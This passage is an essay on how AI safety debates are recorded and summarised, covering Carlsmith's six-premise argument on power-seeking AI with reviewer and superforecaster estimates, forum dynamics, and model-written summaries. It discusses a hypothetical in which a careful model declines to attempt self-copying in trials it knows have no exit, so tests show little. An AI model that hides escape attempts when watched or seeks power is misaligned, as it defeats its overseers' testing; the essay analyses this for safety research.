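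In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. This outcome favoured Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one. Someone who had trusted both men equally would now give Yudkowsky about 67% of their trust on this kind of question. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. The result is also weak evidence about whether AI will transform the world suddenly.

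Christiano had also written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. This written prediction may be more useful than the bet itself, because readers can see which of his beliefs depended on the result and ask him whether they have changed.

### Concrete stories and a very long record

In the last conversation, Shah argued with Yudkowsky about why a system's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its alignment. Yudkowsky claimed that optimists keep their scenarios vague, which lets them imagine a powerful system when someone asks how useful it is and a weak one when someone asks whether it is safe. A participant in the closing discussion compared this to claiming to picture a number that is both odd and even. Showing that 7 is odd and 14 is even doesn't support the claim, which requires a single number that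 is both. Similarly, an optimist should describe at least one future that has all the desired properties at once.

Shah said he didn't understand why any consistent story had to be less hopeful. When someone asked for a concrete story in which things go well, a participant who had been at Berkeley linked to a rough document he had written in one sitting a couple of years earlier. He hadn't mentioned it before because he thought the real disagreement was about how intelligence works, and he might never have shared it if no one had asked publicly.

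The conversations run to 198,846 words by LessWrong's count, which would take more than 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute. One reader praised their openness but asked whether anyone would invest heavily in summarising them. The person who compiled the official index replied that he didn't plan to, and preferred to see others write partial summaries that went deep and included their own views.

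Yudkowsky asked people who summarised the dialogue not to call anything his "main argument", because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. Shah had already drafted a summary that used the phrase, and emailed it to both men to check. Yudkowsky also objected to a sentence in it saying that people should expect a catastrophe unless they found a way to constrain an AI system's goals. He said they should expect one "by default", which leaves open other ways to avoid it. A reader of Shah's first version could have concluded that Yudkowsky saw only one kind of solution.

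The researchers involved mostly knew each other's arguments already. According to *AI views and disagreements AMA*, the five who answered readers' questions in March 2022 worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Outsiders find it harder to engage with the arguments. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a post by an alignment researcher who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, repeats Hanson's explanation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop a private language, which sceptics don't bother to learn, so they attack the general conclusion rather than the specific arguments. The post answers Yudkowsky's specific arguments, which its author could do partly because he already knew the language.

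### Making public dialogue cheaper

Other people reused the chat format. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander began by saying he assumed they could both edit the logs before release. Being able to edit probably makes people more willing to take part, though readers can't see what an editor removed.

In October 2023 LessWrong built the format into its site with a dialogue feature, which let two or more users write to each other on a shared page and publish the exchange as a post. Dai had suggested something similar in 2019, a real-time discussion that people would publish and vote on as one unit. In November the team added a way to find partners. Users privately marked people they would like to talk to and learned when the choice was mutual.

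The feature saved people from assembling a transcript, but it didn't shorten arguments for readers. It also doesn't seem to have become the usual place for the field's biggest disputes. When two opposed groups of forecasters wrote a joint statement in 2025, they worked from conversations at events and a shared draft instead.

LessWrong also tried to help people turn long comment threads into something readable. In 2019 a member of its team expected serious progress on this within a year. When a reader later asked what had happened, another team member replied that he had tried several interfaces for condensing threads but found them all too clunky. He now thought that someone needed to do a larger piece of synthesis. One colleague had already spent hours condensing the comments on several posts by hand.

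### Why researchers stay away

In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, Dai suggested why so few of the researchers at his 2019 retreat posted. People may dislike harsh criticism, downvotes, or getting fewer upvotes than they feel they deserve. They may feel they have lost an argument if the other person gets more votes, or feel ignored when someone stops replying. Writing a comment takes more effort than talking, replies come slowly, and mistakes stay on record.

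Dai noticed that these deterrents also drive away some of the wrong people. A forum needs some unpleasantness to discourage poor posts, but people differ in how much it bothers them. A level high enough to deter a thick-skinned person with bad ideas will also drive away sensitive people with good ones. He suggested disabling downvotes on the AI Alignment Forum, criticising newcomers less and showing authors how many people had read their posts.

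One researcher said in the comments that karma interfered with his research taste, since he didn't want to drift towards the average LessWrong user's preferences. He also thought readers expected the polish of the site's best-known writers, which suits essays better than informal research talk. Another user complained that people voted to cheer or boo instead of judging whether something was worth discussing. Maxwell suggested borrowing from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where an upvote on a question adds ten points and a downvote subtracts only two. This would make a mixed reception less painful, but it wouldn't change which ideas get the most votes.

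Shah's explanation concerned ideas more than feelings. He said that most people on the forums shared an outlook he called "viewpoint X", which he associated with five features:

- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent AI
- a strong focus on utility functions, which assign a number to how good each outcome is
- a demand that every idea connect, by logical steps, to a full solution
- a preference for exact precision over tolerance of errors
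- a security mindset, meaning the habit of looking for ways a system could fail

Shah disagreed most with the emphasis on precision and utility functions and found the other three reasonable in moderation. He was discouraged mainly by the lack of people who thought as he did. He expected many criticisms from people with viewpoint X to be of little use to him, but he would still feel obliged to answer them. He could discuss his work with like-minded colleagues at Berkeley instead.

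If enough people react this way, a modest majority can grow by itself. Suppose 60% of a forum's audience holds one view, and each person's chance of posting equals the share of the audience that agrees with them. People with that view then make up 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, of those who post. If everyone who posted becomes the next audience, the share rises to 84%, and after another round to 96%. Real people are less sensitive than this, and some enjoy disagreeing, but the minority can nearly disappear without anyone excluding them.

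Shah's evidence was suggestive. He classed nearly all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum as viewpoint X, apart from newsletters and a retrospective. He had also written a series about how AI might learn human values, with earlier chapters meant partly to prepare readers with viewpoint X for the chapter that gave his actual view. That chapter got fewer votes than most of the earlier ones. But he did the classifying himself, and readers may have had other reasons to vote less for later chapters. Another participant noted that many MIRI researchers seemed to have moved away from parts of the outlook.

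### Who may post on the Alignment Forum

The researcher who disliked karma said that Alignment Forum membership made some of this worse. Members have special badges and a separate score, which he thought marked them as the officially approved experts. He looked through the member list and found that it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field.

In a later dispute, critics said the forum was more closed than academic publishing, because anyone can submit a paper to a journal but only members can post directly on the forum. Defenders answered that anyone can post on LessWrong and ask an administrator to promote the piece, which they said is far easier than satisfying a journal. After hearing both sides, one participant agreed that the forum was easier to write for than academia but expected academics to keep believing the opposite. The rules were in a post pinned to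 the front page, but one member had never noticed it. Showing visitors a notice when they tried to comment would probably have helped more than changing the rules.

A member of LessWrong's team later explained that the Alignment Forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion. The team had started it when nearly everyone in the field had read Yudkowsky's early essays on rationality. Now that the field was much bigger, he rather wished people had another forum. He was considering renaming the Alignment Forum, starting a broader one or closing the existing one. Another user was frustrated that he or she couldn't post on the Alignment Forum while good posts on LessWrong got lost among weaker ones.

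It's hard to say how far the complaints of 2019 still apply. The best way to find out would be for LessWrong to survey researchers about why they don't post, as Dai suggested. The quick objections to his November 2025 post on illegible problems suggest that public argument still works well for a known author. But some readers of the post had kept similar ideas unpublished, so some old barriers probably remain. Viewpoint X may matter less now, because many experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* expected the first human-level AI to be a modified language model. Studying such a system takes more experiments and less theory about ideal agents. But this is evidence about the field, and voters on the forums may have changed less.

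Counting posts and papers might at least show where the field publishes. Kirchner and co-authors did some of this work in 2022 by collecting alignment research from preprints, forums, blogs and other sources. They concluded that researchers used many media to exchange ideas quickly, and that this made the field hard for young researchers to enter. The collection predates ChatGPT and the field's rapid growth since, so its proportions are now mainly of historical interest. Any such count also treats a two-paragraph post the same as a 40-page paper, and leaves out the best objection to a paper if it appears only in a comment.

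### The joint statement of 2025

In April 2025 two groups published widely read and opposing forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would radically transform the world within about a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicted gradual change like that brought by electricity and the internet. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed 11 points on which both groups agreed. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had written neither forecast, wrote the first draft from conversations with the others, who then revised it until everyone accepted it.

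They agreed, for example, that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that AI alignment was unsolved and that a secret burst of AI progress would be dangerous. They also agreed that there probably wouldn't be "strong AGI" before 2029, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Under most of these headings they explained where they still differed.

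| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Authors of *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI arrive? | Probably within a decade, with progress speeding up once AI automates AI research | Only through a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | Little about how easily AI could do the job; people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
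| When will AI stop failing at simple everyday tasks? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| Can people control AI without solving alignment? | Yes for weaker systems, but other controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Other controls will help manage the effects of AI |

The statement is far shorter than the 2021 logs, and an official could read it before a meeting. It also corrects a common misreading of *AI 2027*. The three *AI 2027* authors who joined the statement gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than 2027. But readers see only the final positions, so they can't tell which arguments changed anyone's mind or which sentences the two sides disagreed about.

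Some of the authors had attended a two-day workshop in July 2025, where they tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. This makes the dispute harder to settle than it looks, because if both groups give an event the same probability, neither gains any credit when it happens. Christiano and Yudkowsky, by contrast, could learn something from a gold medal because one of them thought it twice as likely as the other did.

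A reader of the statement asked each side what evidence from the next two or three years would most change its mind. The reader also asked the *AI 2027* team to suppose that AI does 60 to 70% of AI research tasks by 2027 but people still have to supply the creative ideas. Would the team still expect progress to accelerate dramatically, or would that be normal technology? Kapoor and colleagues said they were still working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives.

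## Written summaries and maintained references

To find out whether Ana is right about the self-copying trials, a reader now has to go through her five pages, the LessWrong thread below them and anything Ben has said in interviews. A good summary would put all of this on one page.

### From scattered remarks to a summary

Suppose Maya decides to write the summary. She collects every version of the argument she can find and notes who made each remark, when, and how confidently. She needs the names because three people repeating Ana's view are only one source, and the dates because Ana may have since abandoned the version Maya found first.

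Maya then writes the argument out as premises:

1. A careful model tries to copy itself only when it expects to succeed.
2. The simulated network has no way out.
3. The model can tell that there is no way out.
4. So a careful model wouldn't try to copy itself in these trials, and its failure to try is almost no evidence that it is safe.

Ana never mentioned the third premise at lunch because everyone at the table took it for granted. But the argument needs it, since a careful model might try to use an exit it wrongly thought it had found. A colleague who trusts the trials doubts this premise because he thinks models are bad at judging whether a network is closed. This is the crux of his disagreement with Ana, and they could test it.

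Maya sends her draft to Ana and Ben and asks whether they would defend each line attributed to them. She then dates the page and names the company report it discusses. She also says what would make the page obsolete, such as new trials in a network with an exit, but someone still has to notice when that happens.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, while he worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote up one of the field's central arguments in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He thanked 22 people for their input, including Christiano, Shah, Shulman, Soares and Yudkowsky, so the report probably contains a good deal of reasoning that had previously circulated in conversations and private drafts.

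The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand fairly accurately what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He gave each premise a probability that it would be true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones were true:

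1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
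6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's long-term future can be: 95%.

Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. The first two premises leave a probability of 52%, and the third cuts it to 21%. The fourth brings it down to about 14% and the fifth to 5.4%, while the last makes little difference.

Carlsmith also explained why each premise might be false. For the second, he thought that people might get most of the benefits of AI from collections of specialised systems that don't plan. For the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. Because he published these reasons along with his 5% estimate, critics can attack them directly.

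He warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The product is a lower bound, because AI systems could cause such a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. On the other hand, he suspected that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, and noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being worried about it.

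In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. If he had changed only the probability of the fifth premise, he would have had to raise it from 40% to at least 78%.

### What the reviewers disputed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess the report. In a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked them for rough probabilities because even these are more informative than words like "plausible". *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) links to 12 reviews, some with Carlsmith's replies, and summarises them in a table. An academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in this format.

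The company Good Judgment later collected forecasts from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The table compares the group's combined answers with those of Carlsmith and two of the original reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
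| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | about 5% | 0.4% | 65% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's product is more than 100 times Garfinkel's. Their estimates differ by a factor of five on the third premise, which concerns how hard alignment is, and by a factor of about three on the fifth, but hardly at all on the second, which concerns incentives. They would therefore learn more from arguing about alignment than about incentives. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power.

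Two people can also reach the same estimate for opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall risk at about 2%. Wallace gave the first premise 10% and the fourth 95%, while the engineer gave the first 90% and the fourth 10%. If both became certain of the first premise, that APS systems were coming by 2070, and kept their other estimates the same, Wallace's overall estimate would rise to about 17%, while the engineer's would barely change.

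The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. Carlsmith wrote in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) that he had moved only somewhat towards their numbers, because the arguments in their reviews hadn't persuaded him much. He was especially reluctant to defer on the sixth premise, which he considered largely a matter of ethics. That seems fair, since a good record of predicting elections is little help in judging how bad a future run by AI systems would be. The same argument is a weaker reason to discount the 5% they gave for disempowerment, because that is a forecast.

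Other people can also reuse numbered premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table matching its claims to Carlsmith's premises, with a warning that they aren't identical. Numbering also makes misquotations easier to correct. When someone later claimed that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, a reader could answer by quoting the second premise, which concerns strong incentives to build systems with all three properties.

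### The objection to multiplying stages

Multiplying the six numbers is mathematically correct if each is conditional on the earlier premises:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The objection is that people are bad at estimating conditional probabilities. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) praised Carlsmith's report as clear and well reasoned but put the risk at 77% or more. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%, so six steps multiply to about 1.5% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. He feared that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from this habit, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

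The error can be large when several premises depend on the same thing. Suppose four premises all depend on whether governments respond well to early accidents, and there is a 50% chance that they will. Each premise has a 90% chance of being true if governments respond badly and a 10% chance if they respond well. Each premise therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four probabilities gives 6%. The right answer is 33%, because if the first premise is true, governments have probably responded badly, which makes the other premises much more likely.

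Soares noticed a similar effect in his own answers. His quick estimates gave 77% with three premises and 69% with six, though he thought the true figure was higher than either. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their answers for the individual premises. Soares would predict this, but it is weak evidence for his view because the product of a group's median answers needn't equal its median overall estimate.

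Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many premises to hold. Nobody should object to multiplying probabilities when the claim is that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. If one underlying factor links the premises, he said, a good summary should make that factor a premise. This seems the right remedy, but the summariser has to know what the factor is, and Carlsmith and Soares partly disagreed about that.

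Soares's deeper complaint was that survival has its own list of conditions. Carlsmith lists what must happen for humanity to lose control, so survival needs only one of those things to fail. For illustration, Soares supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might not need all three to survive. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, had a similar complaint and wanted to start from what a lasting success would require.

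A summary can therefore misrepresent someone even when it quotes all of his numbers accurately. Soares's answers don't fit the six columns in Carlsmith's table because he answered the three-premise version, using his own idea of which AI systems are dangerous. A commenter in the 2021 thread *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* worried that it might be rude to say a careful report's estimate was too low without offering an equally detailed counter-analysis. A questionnaire could help such people by asking first for an overall estimate, then for a probability for each premise, and finally for an explanation of any difference between the overall estimate and the one the premises imply. The superforecasters' version included a question much like the last one.

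### Newsletters, lists, maps and question sites

Carlsmith's report records one person's case in depth at one time. Other kinds of summary record different things, and some need much more upkeep.

Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which he started in 2018, summarised new papers and posts and labelled his opinions separately, so readers could distinguish a paper's claims from his view of it. An old issue is still an accurate record of what a well-informed researcher found important that week, but it doesn't show whether a later paper has refuted one of the results. The newsletter stopped appearing regularly in 2022, and its archive needs almost no maintenance.

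In 2024, AI Impacts published a list of ten arguments for existential risk from AI, with counterarguments. Someone who finds Carlsmith's argument unconvincing can look there for one with different premises. But a list gives little idea of how much weight people put on each argument, and several of the arguments may share an assumption. One of the ten is that experts are worried, which adds little if the experts were relying on the other nine.

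The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project drew the debate as a map in which arrows show which claims depend on others. A map can address part of Soares's objection, because a single box for how suddenly AI improves can feed into several later claims. But the map is hard to maintain, because anyone who changes a box has to understand every claim that depends on it, and most readers would have to learn the specialised modelling software the team used.

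AISafety.info, which the video-maker Rob Miles founded, gives short answers to newcomers' questions. Ana's objection would fit well under a question such as "Why can't tests show that a model is safe?" Readers assume that the answers are current, so the editors have to keep checking them. For a site with 400 answers, checking each one once a year at two hours apiece would take 800 hours, or about 16 hours a week, in addition to the time spent writing new answers.

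The 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety lists the field's lines of research, the people working on each and their recent output. This information goes out of date quickly as people change jobs and projects, so new editions update it. Readers can compare editions to see which lines of research have grown or disappeared. As the word "shallow" in the title suggests, they should not expect a careful assessment of each one.

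Explanations of stable ideas last much longer than pages on changing ones. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) uses the example of t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat picture. A research paper may list its t-SNE settings without explaining the choice of method, whereas an article in the journal Distill explains how t-SNE works and how its pictures can mislead. People can use such an article for years because the method stays the same, but a page on whether companies' safety tests are adequate may need rewriting with every new model.

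### How Arbital and Distill ran out of people

Yudkowsky proposed the website Arbital in 2014 as a kind of successor to Wikipedia. Each page would explain one idea, and the software would order the pages to suit what the reader already knew. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) describes building it. Before he started, Andreev looked for similar projects and found that basically all of them were dead.

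The team mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but feared that a site devoted to it and written mostly by Yudkowsky wouldn't be widely accepted, so they turned to mathematics. Many people said they wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics, but almost nobody would write them. At its height, the site had about a dozen regular writers and perhaps 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from an older guide by Yudkowsky. The team's announcement, *What's up with Arbital?*, also blames the shortage of writers.

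Andreev and his colleagues then tried to make Arbital a place for debate, where readers could attach probabilities to individual claims. He concluded that people weren't willing to put serious work into better debates either. The team also hurt the project by spending months on features that nobody used, and he thought they should have looked for users much earlier.

Work on the project stopped in 2017. By early 2025 new users couldn't register, existing users couldn't log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. LessWrong's team and MIRI then moved the public pages to LessWrong, as the announcement *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains. Those pages included about 250,000 words by Yudkowsky, mostly on AI alignment.

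The move saved the text but didn't bring it up to date. In its list of recommended pages, the LessWrong team had to explain that people would now call a "context disaster" misgeneralization. The team also set a higher bar for editing pages written in one author's voice, which protects good writing but makes the pages harder for others to update. To address this, LessWrong lets users write a competing version, called a lens, which appears as a tab beside the original. Readers choose between versions by liking them. This avoids fights over edits, but an old version that has collected likes for years may stay ahead of a more accurate new one.

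Distill, a journal for explanations, had plenty of readers but couldn't continue. *Research Debt* had complained that explainers had no career path, and the founders hoped that a journal would give them academic credit. In July 2021 Distill's editors, including Chris Olah, announced a one-year hiatus that might become permanent. They no longer believed that a journal would help authors get credit (Distill, 2021). In their view, institutions open to unusual work accepted good articles wherever they appeared, and journal publication didn't persuade the others. They now thought the main obstacle was the effort and rare combination of scientific and design skills that these articles require.

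For some early articles, the volunteer editors gave more than 50 hours of help. They also had to decide whether to accept work by authors they were mentoring, which both sides found difficult. Several editors burned out. The editors also worried that the journal's existence might discourage others from starting something better. A reference site that stops being updated without notice can have the same effect.

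Both projects depended on a few people doing a great deal of work for little or no money, and neither seems to have failed because people didn't want explanations. A funder who wants a lasting reference should therefore pay a named person for a fixed number of hours each year, not only for the launch. If nobody will pay for that, an edition marked with its date would mislead readers less than a site that looks current but isn't maintained.

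### Language models as summarisers

Language models could do much of this work cheaply, and some sites already use them. Longterm Wiki's page about Carlsmith's argument has one data field for a summary, which a language model apparently wrote, and another for how often the page needs updating. It is unclear whether such summaries are accurate enough.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared almost 5,000 model-written summaries of scientific abstracts and articles with the originals. It tested ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some summaries drew broader conclusions than the source supported, for example by changing "the treatment helped these patients" to "the treatment helps patients". The worst model drew broader conclusions in up to 73% of cases.

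Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though in an article for Stuff (2025), the researchers named Claude as the most accurate. Asking for accuracy didn't solve the problem and could make it worse. Peters told Healthcare in Europe that this was concerning because students and policymakers may assume such a request makes a summary more reliable. The researchers suggest lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words.

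Models also overgeneralised more often than people when summarising the same articles. Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70) and describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations. But an odds ratio isn't a ratio of probabilities. If people overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 55%, which is under three times as often. The difference is still large, but the "nearly five times" description shows that human authors can overstate a result too.

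This kind of error would be serious in AI safety. If a company reports that its model didn't try to copy itself in 1,000 trials, a careless summary might say that the model doesn't copy itself. That leaves out the trials, and it is the trials that Ana objects to. Readers may also interpret such a sentence in different ways, since Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, found that laypeople, scientists and language models differ in how they interpret general claims without quantities.

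The study has limits, some of which PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* points out. The study used only a few kinds of prompt and mostly medical research, and experts had written the human summaries. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the 73% figure shouldn't be applied to models available in late 2026. The trend within the study also doesn't show that later models kept getting worse, because developers can train against a fault once somebody has measured it.

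More recent evidence is encouraging but indirect. The 2026 maths-tutoring studies found that language models are good at drawing out experts' tacit knowledge, but the studies measured whether the material helped, and a summary can help a novice even if it misstates what the expert believes. Researchers could test this directly in AI safety by having current models summarise 50 alignment posts and asking each post's author to mark every sentence that claims too much.

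Summaries can introduce errors and omit important details. In one small case, the Effective Altruism Forum's team posted an automatically generated summary under Carlsmith's 2023 post about the superforecasters. The summary had the superforecasters rating alignment difficulty lower than Carlsmith did, though the post gives 58% for them and 40% for him. A commenter pointed out the mistake. The summary also left out the superforecasters' estimate of a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, and that omission makes them look less worried than they were.

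### Checks that need the original author

A careful reader could have caught the alignment-difficulty error without asking Carlsmith. Anyone with the source can check a summary's numbers, dates and conditions, and a second language model could probably do some of this too. These checks should come first, so that the author doesn't spend time correcting figures.

Other errors can't be detected from the text alone. A model could summarise Ana's five pages accurately and still miss the premise that the test subject knows there is no exit, because Ana never wrote it down. The model might suggest that this premise is missing, but only Ana can say whether she relies on it. She also has to confirm how strongly she holds each claim. Yudkowsky made a correction of this kind when he objected to the phrase "main argument" in Shah's summary.

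The author also has to say whether she still believes the argument. A summary of Carlsmith's original report that gave his estimate as 5% would have been accurate in 2021 but misleading by May 2022, after he had revised it. *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, which began as a student's course project, gives both figures, but only Carlsmith could explain which premises had changed. If a summary draws on private remarks, each speaker also has to agree to their publication.

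If Maya sends Ana the four numbered premises, each with its source beside it, Ana needs only about ten minutes to mark each premise as right, wrong or no longer her view. Maya can send the same page again a year later.
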